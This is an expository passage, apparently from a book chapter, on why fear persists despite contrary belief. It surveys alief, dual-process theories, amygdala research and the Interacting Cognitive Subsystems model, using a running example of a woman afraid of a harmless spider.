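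Seymour Epstein, an American personality psychologist, looked for the same kind of conflict in people's bets. In *Conflict Between Intuitive and Rational Processing* (Denes-Raj and Epstein, 1994), participants could win a dollar each time they drew a red jellybean. They chose between a small bowl of ten beans with one red and a large bowl of a hundred with five to nine red.

A draw from the small bowl has a one in ten chance of winning a dollar, so it is worth ten cents on average. A draw from the large bowl is worth nine cents if nine of the beans are red, seven cents if seven are, and five cents if five are, so the large bowl is always the worse bet.

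In *Integration of the Cognitive and the Psychodynamic Unconscious*, Epstein (1994) reports that most people still preferred the large bowl when nine of its beans were red, and that 20 to 30 per cent preferred it even when only five were. Many of them said they knew the small bowl had better odds but felt drawn to the one with more winning beans. Some of those who chose the small bowl said they had to resist choosing the large one, while others could not imagine why anyone would choose it.

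In an earlier experiment, both bowls offered the same one in ten chance. Most people preferred the large bowl, and a considerable proportion of them paid a dime to be sure of drawing from it. Several said they felt foolish. But when Epstein's team only described the choice and offered no money, the vast majority said they had no preference and would not pay a cent. Epstein concluded that people want to appear rational, and that it takes a real prize to bring out the conflict. If he is right, it may matter whether the woman answers questions about spiders in an office or with a spider in front of her.

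Epstein called the fast system "experiential" and the slow one "rational". In his account, the experiential system evolved much earlier, works through images and associations, and is closely tied to emotion. The rational system works through words, numbers and logic. As an example of a conflict between them, he describes people who are afraid of flying and drive great distances instead, feeling safer in the situation they know is more dangerous. He also mentions a 1991 news report about an airliner that had to turn back because a mouse appeared on board and passengers ran screaming into the aisles, which put the plane in more danger than the mouse did.

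The bowls are a clearer case than Linda, because participants could count the beans and many described the conflict themselves. The strength of the pull is less certain. Mathieu Lefebvre, Ferdinand Vieider and Marie Claire Villeval reported in 2011 that the preference for the large bowl disappeared when they offered larger rewards and removed the effects of the order in which people saw the choices. Choosing the large bowl when it holds nine red beans also costs only one cent a draw on average, so people lose little by following the feeling, whereas a person with a phobia may turn down a good job to avoid flying. The bets show that people can feel drawn to a bet they know is worse, but that pull may be much weaker than a fear.

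### Alief

In *Alief and Belief*, the philosopher Tamar Gendler (2008) proposes the word "alief" for the automatic response, which she thinks psychologists and philosophers need a new word to describe. In a typical alief, a representation of something, a feeling and a readiness to act are linked by association, so they occur together. Something in the surroundings or a thought can trigger an alief, and the person may not notice.

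Gendler's leading example is the glass walkway at the Grand Canyon. The visitor sees what looks like the edge of a cliff, feels anxious, and her muscles prepare to step back. Gendler describes the content of the whole state roughly as "Not a safe place to be! Get off!!". When the same person steps onto a wooden porch, she also has aliefs, but they agree with her beliefs about the porch, so nobody notices them.

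Gendler argues that more familiar mental states don't explain why a visitor hesitates on the glass. The visitor is not deceiving herself, since she will readily say that the walkway is safe. She hasn't forgotten that it is safe either, or she would do something much more dramatic than hesitate. To show that the visitor is not in doubt, Gendler imagines having to cross a glass bridge over a chasm to reach her own child, who is in danger on the far side. She thinks she would manage it, because she would be as certain that the bridge was safe as if it were opaque. "Still, I hesitate; still, I shudder," she writes.

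High places can also make people dizzy, which is a problem for this example. Gendler says in a note that what visitors see does not match the position they sense through their inner ear and muscles, and that this mismatch produces vertigo. Some of their discomfort may therefore have little to do with danger.

Her other main source, the work of the psychologist Paul Rozin, does not have this problem. In one study, people ate a square piece of good chocolate fudge. Rozin and his colleagues then offered them two more pieces of the same fudge, one shaped like a muffin and the other like realistic dog faeces. People were very reluctant to eat the second. Rozin's participants were also unwilling to eat soup from a brand-new bedpan, or to drink juice after someone had stirred a sterilised dead cockroach into it.

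Another of Rozin's experiments is closer to fear. Participants watched an experimenter pour sugar into two bottles. They then labelled one bottle "sugar" and the other "sodium cyanide", choosing for themselves which was which. They were still reluctant to eat sugar from the bottle marked as cyanide, though they knew this was foolish. In 1990 the researchers replaced the cyanide label with one that read "not sodium cyanide, not poison", with a skull and crossbones. The effect was weaker, but people were still considerably reluctant to have a sweet drink made with that sugar.

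Gendler emphasizes the word "not" on the label. The participants did not believe that the bottle held cyanide, and the label did not invite them to imagine that it did. She concludes that the word "cyanide" was enough to trigger the associated feeling and the urge to avoid the drink, regardless of the other words on the label. That would also help to explain why it does the woman little good to repeat to herself that the spider is not dangerous.

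Gendler also relied on experiments by the psychologist John Bargh and others, in which reading certain words seemed to change people's behaviour without their knowledge. She thought hundreds of studies had put the basic effect beyond reasonable doubt. Other laboratories have since failed to reproduce some of the most famous results, so her case now depends more on Rozin's experiments and the everyday examples. Rozin's participants lost very little by refusing the fudge or the drink, so their reluctance may have been as mild as the preference for the larger bowl of jellybeans.

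### Is alief anything new?

Mandelbaum (2013), in *Against Alief*, asks what sort of representation an alief contains. If it contains a complete thought, such as "that bottle contains cyanide", then an alief is hard to tell apart from a belief, because beliefs also come with feelings and a readiness to act. Someone who believes there is a tiger in her bed will be frightened and ready to run.

The alternative is that an alief contains only associated ideas, such as cyanide, danger and avoidance. Mandelbaum argues that such an alief can't explain why Rozin's participants avoided one particular bottle and not the window or the experimenter, so something must connect the danger to the bottle.

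Mandelbaum's other argument is that the supposed aliefs seem to take part in reasoning. In research he describes, people would pay a lot for clothing worn by a celebrity they admired, but much less if they learned it had since been washed. If the clothing merely reminded them of the celebrity, washing ought to make little difference. The lower price makes sense if they think, without admitting it to themselves, that something of the celebrity had been left in the cloth. Mandelbaum suspects that such thoughts are ordinary beliefs, held unconsciously and for no good reason, and that people often hold contradictory beliefs.

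If he is right, the woman with the spider believes it is dangerous, and she again faces the charge of contradiction. But his argument about the bottle seems weaker in her case. She can see the spider, and if a sight can set off fear directly, as perceptualists think, she does not need a further thought to connect the fear to the spider. The washed clothing is harder to explain this way, because the buyers' reaction depends on something they know about laundry, not on anything they see.

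Mandelbaum says he would accept aliefs as a separate category if they were complete thoughts that evidence hardly affected and that changed only through something like habit. Many clinicians would recognise phobias in that description.

Greg Currie and Anna Ichino also deny that Gendler has found a new mental state. They think familiar states can explain her examples, and that imagination is a better candidate than she allows. A defender of imagination could say that most people who read "not cyanide" briefly picture cyanide, much as people who try not to think of an elephant usually think of one. Hume explained the fear felt by the man in the iron cage in the same way. Gendler objects that people can imagine more or less what they like but cannot choose their aliefs. However, vivid images often come to people uninvited, for example when they try to sleep after a horror film, so the difference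 may be smaller than she suggests.

The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel questions whether the woman must either believe or not believe that the spider is harmless. Schwitzgebel (2008) describes a "trembling Stoic", who accepts the arguments that death is not bad but still trembles in the face of it. *Acting Contrary to Our Professed Beliefs* describes Ben, who reads in an email that a bridge on his way to work is closed. He sees at once that he will have to take another route, but he drives towards the closed bridge the next morning and again the day after.

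In *A Dispositional Approach to Attitudes*, Schwitzgebel argues that to believe something is to be inclined to act, feel and think in the ways typical of people who believe it, rather than to have a sentence stored in a "Belief Box" in the mind. Someone who fully believed that the spider was harmless would say so, feel calm and be willing to pick it up. The woman would say so, but she is not calm and won't pick it up. Schwitzgebel says that she is in between believing and not believing, as a man who has lost some of his hair is in between being bald and not bald.

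Albahari (2014) lists five ways to describe such people. They may believe what they say, what their behaviour suggests, or both at once. They may also switch between the two, or be in between believing and not believing, as Schwitzgebel holds. Albahari accepts that alief is a real category but thinks it explains less than Gendler claims. Gendler rejects the "in-between" description for her own examples because Schwitzgebel originally applied it to cases like gradual forgetting and beliefs that vary with mood, whereas a visitor to the glass walkway is sure that it will hold.

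Schwitzgebel's view has the advantage of not implying that the woman contradicts herself, but it only describes her condition. Her inclinations divide systematically. What she says and predicts fits the belief, while her pounding heart and her urge to keep away do not. Some theorists think the way the brain works explains why her inclinations divide this way.

### A module for fear

In *What Emotions Really Are* (1997), the philosopher Paul Griffiths argues that fear, anger, disgust, surprise, sadness and joy are, in their basic form, affect programs. An affect program is a brief, coordinated set of reactions, including a facial expression, movements such as flinching, and changes in the voice, hormones and heartbeat. Griffiths thinks that a quick and fairly unintelligent mechanism triggers each program and makes little use of what the person believes. If that mechanism classes the spider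 as a threat while the woman concludes that it is harmless, she will show all the signs of fear and sincerely deny that there is any danger. He thinks that ordinary thinking can also set off these reactions, as it does in the student who believes she has failed her exam.

The psychologists Arne Öhman and Susan Mineka proposed a more detailed theory in 2001. They think evolution has given humans and other mammals a fear module, a specialised mechanism for detecting threats and learning to fear them. They say it has four properties.

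- It is selective, which means that it responds most readily to things that often threatened our ancestors, such as snakes.
- It is automatic, so it can start to work before a person is aware of what she has seen.
- It is encapsulated, which means that conscious thought has little influence on it once it has started.
- It has its own circuit in the brain, centred on the amygdala, a small cluster of cells deep in each side of the brain.

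Mineka and Michael Cook had found good evidence of selectivity in monkeys. Rhesus monkeys raised in a laboratory had no fear of snakes, but learned to fear toy snakes by watching films of other monkeys reacting to them with fear. When Cook and Mineka edited the films so that the same frightened monkeys seemed to be reacting to flowers, the monkeys that watched them did not learn to fear flowers. Encapsulation matters more than selectivity for recalcitrant fear, and the evidence for it comes largely from experiments that test whether fear of snakes and spiders resists instruction.

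The theory fits the woman's fear of spiders well and can be extended to heights. It fits fear of flying less well because our ancestors never flew, although a passenger may be reacting to the height or to being unable to get out.

### Two routes to the amygdala

The American neuroscientist Joseph LeDoux worked out how such a circuit could react before a person has had time to think. He taught rats to fear a sound by following it with a shock, then looked for the parts of the brain they needed to learn this. Rats could still learn to fear the sound after he had destroyed the auditory cortex, which analyses sound in detail, but not after he had destroyed the auditory part of the thalamus, which relays signals from the ears to the cortex.

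LeDoux concluded that signals travel from the thalamus to the amygdala by two routes, a direct one that is fast but crude and one through the cortex that is slower but more exact. In rats, a signal takes about 12 milliseconds by the direct route and nearly twice as long through the cortex. In *The Emotional Brain* (1996), he imagines a hiker who freezes at the sight of a thin, curved shape on the path. The direct route sets off this reaction before the cortex has distinguished a stick from a snake.

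These routes are harder to study in people. Constantino Méndez-Bértolo and colleagues (2016) recorded from electrodes in the amygdala of patients preparing for epilepsy surgery. The amygdala began to respond to pictures of frightened faces after 74 milliseconds, sooner than the visual cortex did. But it showed no early response to pictures of upsetting scenes, so the quick route may serve only some kinds of threat.

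The two routes explain why the hiker jumps, but much less about why the woman is still afraid ten minutes later, when her cortex has had plenty of time to identify the spider and pass this on to the amygdala. LeDoux thought the wiring was partly responsible. The connections from the amygdala to the cortex are stronger than those in the other direction, which would make it easier for fear to disturb thinking than for thinking to calm fear. He also thought the amygdala keeps what it has learned for a very long time, so a bad experience in childhood could still affect an adult who hardly remembers it.

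### Reactions without knowledge, and feelings without an amygdala

Antoine Bechara and colleagues (1995) found evidence in three patients that bodily fear and knowledge of danger depend on different parts of the brain. They showed the patients coloured slides and sounded a loud boat horn after one of the colours. Healthy people soon began to sweat at that colour, and could say afterwards which colour the horn had followed.

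One of the patients, known as S.M., had lost the amygdala on both sides of her brain to a rare genetic disease. The horn made her sweat, but she never began to sweat at the colour that came before it, although she could say which colour that was. A second patient had damage on both sides to the hippocampus, a region essential for forming new memories of facts and events. He sweated at the right colour but could not say which one came with the horn. A third patient, who had damage to both regions, neither sweated at the colour nor knew which it was.

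This is probably the clearest evidence that sweating at a danger signal and knowing about the danger can occur separately, but it comes from only three people. The man with the damaged hippocampus answered the questions after the slides ended, so he may have expected the horn while watching and then forgotten. None of the three had a recalcitrant fear. Each lacked the bodily reaction, the knowledge, or both, whereas the woman with the spider has both and they conflict.

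For years people took LeDoux's work to mean that the amygdala produces the feeling of fear, a reading he has come to regret. In 2016, he and the psychiatrist Daniel Pine proposed that two sets of circuits are involved. One, which includes the amygdala, detects threats and controls defensive responses such as freezing and a faster heartbeat. The other, mostly in the cortex, produces the conscious feeling of fear and also supports attention and working memory, the ability to hold information in mind for a short time.

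One of LeDoux and Pine's reasons for this view was that pictures of threats shown too briefly for people to see can still cause activity in the amygdala and make people sweat, although they report no fear. They also thought the view would explain why research on anxiety drugs had been so disappointing. Scientists usually test new drugs by measuring how animals behave under threat, and a drug that makes a rat less timid may do little for a patient's feelings.

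If they are right, the amygdala may explain the woman's pounding heart and her step back, but not directly why she feels afraid. Her feeling and her judgement would both depend on the cortex, so it would be puzzling that she knows she is safe but doesn't feel safe. A likely answer is that the feeling also draws on her pounding heart, her urge to leave and her memories of earlier frights, which don't go away when she reminds herself of the facts.

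Michael Fanselow and Zachary Pennington, who study fear in animals, replied in 2018 that this would take psychiatry back to its "dark ages", when doctors had little to rely on except what patients told them. They think that a single fear system, centred on the amygdala, produces the feeling, the behaviour and the bodily changes, which do not always match because other things influence each of them separately. In their view, people's descriptions of their feelings are no more reliable than the other measures. They also point out that research on extinction in animals contributed a great deal to exposure therapy, in which patients repeatedly face what they fear, and that the therapy helps patients feel better as well as behave differently.

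In a 2011 study relevant to both positions, Justin Feinstein and colleagues took S.M. to a shop that sold exotic pets. S.M., who is almost the reverse of the woman in the living room, had always said that she hated snakes and spiders and tried to avoid them. But in the shop she held a snake for several minutes, asked to touch more dangerous ones and reported only curiosity.

In 2013, Feinstein's team asked S.M. and two other patients without a working amygdala, a pair of identical twins, to take a single breath of air containing 35 per cent carbon dioxide. This is safe but briefly feels like suffocating. All three patients had a panic attack, compared with three of twelve healthy volunteers. People can therefore feel intense fear without an amygdala, at least when the cause is inside their own bodies.

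The panic attacks support LeDoux and Pine's view. The visit to the pet shop supports Fanselow and Pennington's, since S.M. seems to have lost both the feeling of fear towards snakes and the usual reactions when she lost her amygdala. LeDoux and Pine could reply that the amygdala normally contributes to the feeling by changing the state of the body, but that the feeling arises elsewhere. In either case, it is no longer tenable to treat the amygdala as the fast system that produces fear by itself.

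### Do the features belong together?

Most dual-process theorists have described their two systems with long lists of contrasts. Epstein, for example, describes one system as fast, emotional, automatic and crude, and the other as slow, logical, conscious and precise. Critics object that these features often don't occur together. An experienced driver changes gear quickly and with little effort, but does so on purpose and can stop if she wants to. Gigerenzer and Regier similarly complained that Sloman treated several older distinctions as one.

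Evans and Stanovich (2013) begin their defence of the theory by quoting such critics, among them Gideon Keren and Yaacov Schul, who say that two-system theories "lack conceptual clarity". Evans and Stanovich respond by dropping most of the list from their definition. They define slow thinking by its use of working memory, and fast thinking as whatever runs by itself once something has triggered it. Speed, emotion and error often accompany these features but are not part of the definition. This makes the theory easier to defend but less informative. The critics still maintain that a single system could explain the same results.

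*Implicit and explicit systems differently predict possible dangers* (Manassero, Mana and colleagues, 2019) reports an experiment on learned fear that shows why the long lists are risky. The experimenters taught people that a low tone came with a mild shock and a higher one did not. The next day they played the old tones along with new ones of slightly different pitch. One group of 18 people sweated much more at the original shock tone than at the new tone that resembled it. A second group of 18 had to say which of the two they had heard with the shock, and they were right only 51 per cent of the time, no better than guessing. Yet when the experimenters asked some of these people whether the two tones were the same or different, they nearly always answered correctly.

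According to Epstein's list, the fast system should lump similar things together and the slow one should tell them apart. In this experiment the opposite happened. The comparison is imperfect, because different people took the two tests, and sweating at a tone is a different kind of measure from choosing between two tones. But the result suggests that bodily fear can make fine distinctions.

The psychologist Wim De Neys raised a more general doubt in 2023. In the experiments he draws on, people first give the answer that comes to mind, under time pressure and while remembering something else, and may then think again. Many of those who end up with the right answer had it from the start, so De Neys denies that correct answers come only from the slow system. He thinks that several quick intuitions compete, and that people begin to deliberate when none is clearly strongest.

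His point applies to the woman and the spider. She has known for years that house spiders are harmless, and this comes to mind as soon as she sees one, so her judgement may be nearly as fast and effortless as her fear. But new information from a biologist would change her judgement and probably not her fear. Theorists who accept this can drop the words "fast" and "slow" and still hold that fear and judgement respond to different things. They can also propose more than two levels of processing, or a single system that weighs different kinds of evidence.

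### Where dual-process theorists would put their money

According to Gendler, the woman should back what she says she believes when offered the bet on her neighbour's safety. Epstein would be less sure, because a bet on paper might bring out only her considered opinion. With real money and a real spider, the fast system might pull her into accepting slightly worse odds, as it did with the jellybeans. Even so, she should pay very little to insure her neighbour against the spider, even if she would pay a great deal to keep away from it herself. If she paid heavily for both, Gendler would have to concede that she had doubts, and Mandelbaum's claim that she holds a contradictory belief would look more plausible.

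Reassurance should immediately change what the woman says but leave at least some of her reactions unchanged. Öhman and Mineka would expect this above all for ancient threats, while a fear that came from something she had merely heard might disappear with better information. LeDoux and Pine would expect her bodily reactions to resist reassurance more than her feelings do.

All these theorists would expect argument alone to do little to treat such a fear. Epstein says the experiential system changes slowly, through repeated or intense experience, and Gendler thinks people change their aliefs by building up new associations. Both would therefore have the woman move closer to the spider and, like Laasik, would expect her fear to fade even if her opinion of the spider stayed the same.

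## Several levels of meaning

Two-system theories work best for simple reactions, such as the hiker's jump at a curved stick. They fit less well with what therapists hear from patients, whose stubborn feelings often have elaborate content. A depressed man may keep thinking that he is a useless father, agree that the evidence is against it, and still feel useless. No quick alarm could detect uselessness in a father as it might detect a snake. The idea draws on years of family life and on a view of what fathers should be, yet it persists despite his considered judgement, much as the woman's fear of the spider persists despite hers. Several clinicians concluded that the mind handles meaning at more than one level, and that a person can change her mind at one level without changing it at the level that produces emotion.

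### Head and heart

In *From Darkness to Hope*, Da Silva (2025) recalls asking her supervisor why a client who agreed with a new view of a traumatic experience did not feel that it was true. The supervisor called it "a head-heart disconnect". *What changes in cognitive therapy* discusses clients who understand that their thoughts are irrational but do not feel that they are, and attributes this to tacit knowledge, which people have but cannot put into words.

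In 2007 the clinical psychologist Richard Stott named the problem rational-emotional dissociation. As Counselling Directory's *Tussles between the head and heart* summarises his paper, it occurs when someone holds two ideas at once, "I believe X rationally" and "It feels as if X is false". The depressed father is one of Stott's examples. Another is the person who is frightened by a horror film despite knowing there is nothing to fear, so the dissociation can be harmless. Stott thought that several psychological and neurological mechanisms could produce it.

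His definition covers more than recalcitrant fear, since a person can feel that something is false without any strong emotion. The phrase "it feels as if" also leaves open whether the second idea is a belief at all, which is what the philosophers were arguing about.

The founders of cognitive therapy had a simpler answer. In their 1979 manual on depression, Aaron Beck and his colleagues advised therapists to explain that nobody believes things "emotionally", and that a patient who says he believes something intellectually but not emotionally is talking about how strongly he believes it. Albert Ellis, who founded a rival form of cognitive therapy, had said something similar in 1963. He thought people with "intellectual" insight hold the sensible view weakly and only occasionally, while people with "emotional" insight hold it strongly and most of the time.

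If they are right, the woman is perhaps 90 per cent sure that the spider is harmless, and more evidence should help. This may well be true of many patients. It is less convincing for her, because she would bet a good deal on the spider being harmless and is certain of many things on weaker evidence. The British clinical psychologist John Teasdale thought it was a mistake to treat "intellectual" and "emotional" belief as differing only in degree, and proposed that they are two kinds of meaning.

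### Interacting Cognitive Subsystems

The theory Teasdale used began as an account of short-term memory. Philip Barnard, a psychologist at the Medical Research Council's Applied Psychology Unit in Cambridge, published it in 1985 as Interacting Cognitive Subsystems (ICS). Teasdale joined the Unit a few years later, and the two extended the theory to emotion in a 1991 paper and a 1993 book, *Affect, Cognition and Change*.

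Barnard (2024), in *The Interacting Cognitive Subsystems (ICS) project*, compares the mind to a railway system with nine hubs. Each hub is a subsystem that works with one kind of information, which he calls its code. All nine have the same internal design. Each keeps a record of the information that passes through it, picks out regular patterns, and translates its own code into other codes, which it sends to other subsystems without direction from a central controller.

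| Subsystem | What its code describes |
|---|---|
| Visual | Light, colour and movement |
| Acoustic | Pitch, loudness and other qualities of sound |
| Body-state | Muscle tension, pressure, temperature, pain, taste, smell |
| Object | Shapes and their arrangement in space |
| Morphonolexical | The sound pattern of words |
| Propositional | Specific facts about particular things |
| Implicational | The overall sense of a situation |
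| Articulatory | Movements for speaking |
| Limb | Movements of the rest of the body |

The 1985 version had eight subsystems. Barnard and Teasdale added one for bodily states because they could not properly explain emotion without it.

Two of the nine subsystems in Teasdale and Barnard's model deal with meaning. Propositional meaning consists of definite claims that can be put in a sentence and are true or false, such as "that is a house spider". Implicational meaning is a felt sense of a whole situation that no single sentence expresses. Teasdale and Barnard illustrate the difference with Keats's poem "La Belle Dame sans Merci", in which a knight loiters by a lake where the sedge has withered "and no birds sing". A prose version that mentioned a soldier, dead reeds and an absence of birdsong would keep most of the facts but lose the desolation. Readers get that feeling from the sound, rhythm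 and imagery together with the facts, and most would struggle to say exactly what they have grasped.

In ICS, intellectual belief is propositional and emotional belief is implicational, and only implicational meaning leads directly to emotion. The father believes the sentence "I am not a useless father" at the propositional level but has a sense of himself as useless at the implicational level. Because the two levels use different codes, reasoning about the sentence need not change the sense.

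This also offers a way round Greenspan's objection that judgementalism makes the woman contradict herself. She accepts a sentence and has a sense of the situation that does not fit it, but she does not accept the sentence's opposite. Philosophers would still ask whether a sense of danger can be mistaken. If it can, implicational meaning is close to what perceptualists have in mind, except that it draws on words and memories as well as sights.

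Barnard places the generation of emotion at the most abstract level of the mind, whereas two-system theorists usually place it in the older and cruder half. He counts the senses as a first step of abstraction, words and spatial forms as a second, propositions as a third and implicational meaning, which generates feeling, as a fourth. Its abstraction allows it to contain an idea like uselessness in a father. It also takes input straight from the eyes, the ears and the body, so it can respond before the propositional level has identified what is there. In 2006 Barnard and Jon May argued that thinking dominated by implicational meaning will look like Kahneman's System 1, and thinking dominated by propositional meaning like System 2, although a single mind with nine parts is doing both.

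### From the wall to the pounding heart

Suppose the woman walks into her living room and the spider runs a little way up the wall. Her visual subsystem registers something dark moving in jerks and sends this information along two paths.

On the longer line, her object subsystem works out the shape of a small body with long legs, and her propositional subsystem identifies a house spider. The propositional subsystem also stores what she has read and heard about house spiders, including the fact that they are harmless. She can easily put this fact into words, so when her neighbour asks whether the spider is dangerous, she says no.

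The shorter line runs directly from the visual subsystem to the implicational one. There the dark, jerky movement fits a pattern she has built up over many earlier frights, in which such a sight came with a lurch in the stomach and a wish to leave the room. The implicational subsystem treats the new scene as another case of the same kind and signals her muscles and internal organs, so her heart speeds up and she steps back.

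The body-state subsystem registers the woman's pounding heart and tense muscles and passes this information to the implicational level, where it too is part of the pattern for danger. Su, Bowman and Barnard, in *Emotional Modulation of Temporal Attention*, built a computer model of this circuit. They assume that the circuit runs quickly and needs no attention, whereas the exchange between the two levels of meaning is slow. They also assume that attention can examine only one stream of information at a time. If they are right, the woman cannot attend to the facts about spiders and to her heartbeat at once, but her heartbeat keeps adding to her fear while she thinks about something else.

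Meanwhile the propositional subsystem also sends its conclusion that the spider is harmless to the implicational level, where it becomes one element of a pattern. The look of the spider, the way it runs, the heartbeat and the traces of earlier frights still point to danger, and together they outweigh it. Repeating "it's harmless" only sends the same element again, and on this theory it could even backfire. If she has whispered those words to herself in front of every spider for twenty years, trembling each time, they may have become part of the frightening pattern.

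The neighbour sees the same dark shape and knows the same fact, but for him the sight fits a different pattern, that of small household nuisances. In the student who thought she had failed her exam, the frightening pattern came almost entirely from the propositional subsystem, so good news was enough to change it.

The bodily circuit also helps explain why the woman is still afraid ten minutes later, a question that LeDoux's two routes to the amygdala left open. In ICS, her racing heart and her sense of danger sustain each other, so the fear does not depend on the first glimpse.

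Some evidence suggests that ICS gives the body too large a part. If a pounding heart did much to sustain fear, beta-blockers should calm people more reliably than they do, though a defender of ICS could reply that the drugs remove only one of several inputs. The panic that carbon dioxide caused in S.M., the woman without a working amygdala, fits the theory better, since it suggests that signals from inside the body can produce fear by a separate route.

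### When the two levels lock together

Teasdale and Barnard developed their account mainly to explain why depression lasts. The implicational level can generate propositions as well as receive them, so a depressed man's general sense that he is a failure produces particular thoughts, for example that he will spoil his daughter's birthday. The propositional subsystem sends the thought back to the implicational level, where it fits the sense of failure and renews it, which produces another such thought. Teasdale and Barnard call this state interlock. It takes up the subsystems that the man would need for thinking about anything else, and he tends to attend to the stream of verbal thoughts and neglect his wider sense of the situation.

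Contradicting the thoughts one by one may not end this. If a friend convinces the man that the birthday will go well, his sense of failure remains and can produce another thought, perhaps that his daughter deserves a better father.

Barnard thinks that worry in anxiety works in a similar way, except that anxious people often cannot control their bodily arousal, which tends to be low in depressed people who brood. The implicational level therefore receives a stream of alarming signals from the body along with the thoughts. The woman at the door might wonder whether the spider will get behind the sofa, whether it will be there tonight, and whether there are more. She could reject each of these as a reason for fear and still be more afraid at the end.

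### Other ways of dividing the levels

An earlier theory with several levels came out of a debate about whether emotion requires thought. In the early 1980s the American psychologist Robert Zajonc argued that people can like or fear something before they have any thoughts about it, and Richard Lazarus replied that every emotion depends on an appraisal. In 1987 Howard Leventhal and Klaus Scherer suggested that Zajonc and Lazarus were mostly disagreeing about the word "cognition", because appraisal can happen at levels that involve very different amounts of thinking.

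Leventhal had distinguished three levels. At the sensory-motor level, people have inborn reactions to events such as a sudden noise or a loss of support. At the schematic level, they have memories that combine earlier emotional situations with the feelings and bodily reactions that went with them, and a similar situation revives the combination automatically. At the conceptual level, they have knowledge that they can state and reason about. The spider's sudden run might startle the woman at the sensory-motor level and revive old frights at the schematic level, even though she knows at the conceptual level that it is harmless. Leventhal's schematic level is fairly close to Teasdale and Barnard's implicational one. But in his theory all three levels take part in producing emotion, while in ICS everything that affects emotion has to pass through the implicational level.

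Scherer asked what people evaluate at each level. According to *Embracing the Emotion in Emotional Intelligence Measurement*, his component process model identifies "a set of appraisal dimensions" by which people judge events, and particular combinations of these judgements generate particular emotions. Scherer describes the dimensions as a series of checks, in which the person registers whether something is new, whether it is pleasant, whether it matters to her aims, what is likely to follow, whether she can cope with it and whether it violates her standards. One test of emotional intelligence bases its questions on these checks. In one item, a man at an interesting talk keeps having to answer questions from the person next to him, and test takers have to work out what he feels.

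Leventhal and Scherer proposed that each check can run at any of the three levels. When the woman checks what the spider might do, her conceptual answer is "nothing", but her schematic answer is that something horrible is about to happen. On other checks she may have no conflict. She finds the spider sudden and unpleasant, which is consistent with what she knows about its bite. Part of what she calls fear may therefore be compatible with her judgement, and theories that treat the fear as a single message of danger easily leave out this possibility.

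In 1997, the British clinical psychologists Mick Power and Tim Dalgleish adapted much of ICS into a model called SPAARS (Schematic, Propositional, Analogical and Associative Representational Systems). The analogical system deals with images and sensations, the propositional one with statements, and the schematic one with general models of the self and the world. Power and Dalgleish proposed that emotion has two parallel sources, and *Two Routes to Emotion* (Power and Dalgleish, 1999) sets out what this means for therapy.

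Emotion can arise by two routes. In the first, the schematic system appraises an event against the person's goals. The second runs through the associative system. Khetrapal's *SPAARS Approach* describes it as the direct route, "in which the appraisals have become automatized". An appraisal can become automatic through repetition, or evolution may have prepared it in advance. Propositions cannot produce emotion directly and work through one of the two routes.

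In SPAARS the woman's two reactions can both be emotional. Seeing the spider sets off fear by the automatic route. At the schematic level she recognises that it threatens nothing she cares about, and may feel embarrassed or amused at herself for being afraid. People commonly report such mixtures. ICS can describe them too, but only as a blend, because in ICS all feeling comes from one level.

Chris Brewin's account, in *Understanding cognitive behaviour therapy* (2006), starts from research on memory and has less to do with levels. He proposes that people have many memories of themselves and the world that compete to be retrieved. In someone prone to anxiety, a small cue will bring back frightening ones. He argues that successful therapy leaves these memories unaltered but gives the person better ones and makes them easier to retrieve, so that they win the competition more often.

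In Brewin's account, an older memory wins out over the woman's textbook knowledge in the living room, although the knowledge wins easily when she talks about spiders in a café. This resembles Beck's idea of two sets of beliefs, one used at a distance and one close up. Both accounts have trouble explaining how she can state the fact and feel the fear at the same time. Brewin could answer that the competing memories are not always of the same kind. In earlier work on post-traumatic stress, he and his colleagues had separated memories that people can deliberately put into words from memories that return only when something in the surroundings triggers them. Her knowledge could then control what she says while the older memory controls how she reacts. This addition brings his account much closer to those with two levels.

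### Evidence for separate levels

Teasdale's best-known test used unfinished sentences. Gordon Bower's theory, the leading one at the time, held that a low mood makes gloomy ideas come to mind more easily. Teasdale, Taylor and colleagues (1995), in *Depressive thinking*, gave 41 depressed patients and 40 other people sentences such as "If I could always be right then others would __ me." Bower's theory predicted that the patients would write words like "dislike". Teasdale expected the opposite, because he thought depressed people interpret their lives through a general model in which their worth depends on success and approval. Under that model, always being right would make others like them.

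The patients gave more positive answers than the other group. Sheppard and Teasdale (1996) found the same in another study. In *Depressive Thinking and Dysfunctional Schematic Mental Models*, Teasdale and colleagues (1998) tested 98 depressed members of a self-help organisation and 50 people who were not depressed. The depressed group again gave more positive answers, but most of the difference came from those having psychiatric treatment.

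The test was clever because Bower's theory and Teasdale's predicted opposite results. The result counts against the idea that depression just brings up more negative words, but it is much weaker evidence that there are two levels of meaning. "If I succeed, people will like me" is an ordinary sentence, and Beck had long held that depressed people believe such things. The task also measured what people wrote, not what they felt, and it concerned depression, so it is at best indirect evidence about fear.

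A more direct experiment used tone of voice, which was meant to carry implicational meaning, while the words themselves carried propositional meaning. Twenty-six first-year students listened to 120 recorded words and decided as quickly as they could whether each word's meaning was emotional or neutral. In a separate task, they made the same decision about the speaker's expression. Tone affected their judgements of the words, but word meaning had no overall effect on their judgements of tone. Listeners therefore seem to take in tone largely without regard to the words, which partly supports ICS. But tone and word meaning are different properties of a sound, so almost any theory would predict some independence between them.

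Su and colleagues point to errors that people make when they grasp only the gist. Asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, most people answer two, although they know it was Noah. Few make this mistake when the question names Nixon instead. Moses fits the general idea of an elderly man in the Bible, and that seems to be all that many listeners check. Some people with deep dyslexia, a reading disorder that follows brain damage, read "lion" as "tiger", as if they had kept only the broad sense of the word.

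These cases show that people can have a general meaning without a specific one. But someone who notices the word "Moses" corrects herself and is no longer drawn to the wrong answer, whereas the woman is still afraid of the spider after noticing everything there is to notice.

The computer model reproduces results from a task in which words flash past in quick succession and people have to report one of them. They often miss it if it comes soon after a word that has caught their attention, and threatening words change the timing of this lapse in anxious people. Su and colleagues got the same change in timing by assuming that only very anxious people produce enough bodily feedback to interfere with attention. Since they extended an older model to fit these results, the match shows that ICS can accommodate them but not that it would have predicted them.

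Direct evidence about fear was scarce for a long time. Elsey (2020), in *Fighting against fear*, discusses Stott and ICS alongside Gendler's idea of alief and says he knew of no experiments on fear-related beliefs that clearly demonstrated the clinical ideas. He tried to demonstrate them by having people bet on what would happen when they met a spider.

### A theory that fits too much

Critics usually object that ICS can explain almost anything. If reassurance calms someone, the explanation is that the propositional input was strong enough to change the pattern, and if it does not, that the other inputs were stronger. Unless researchers can measure the strength of each input beforehand, either outcome fits the theory. Researchers have also used the same nine subsystems to explain insomnia, anorexia, schizophrenia, craving, the use of computer menus, film editing and modern dance.

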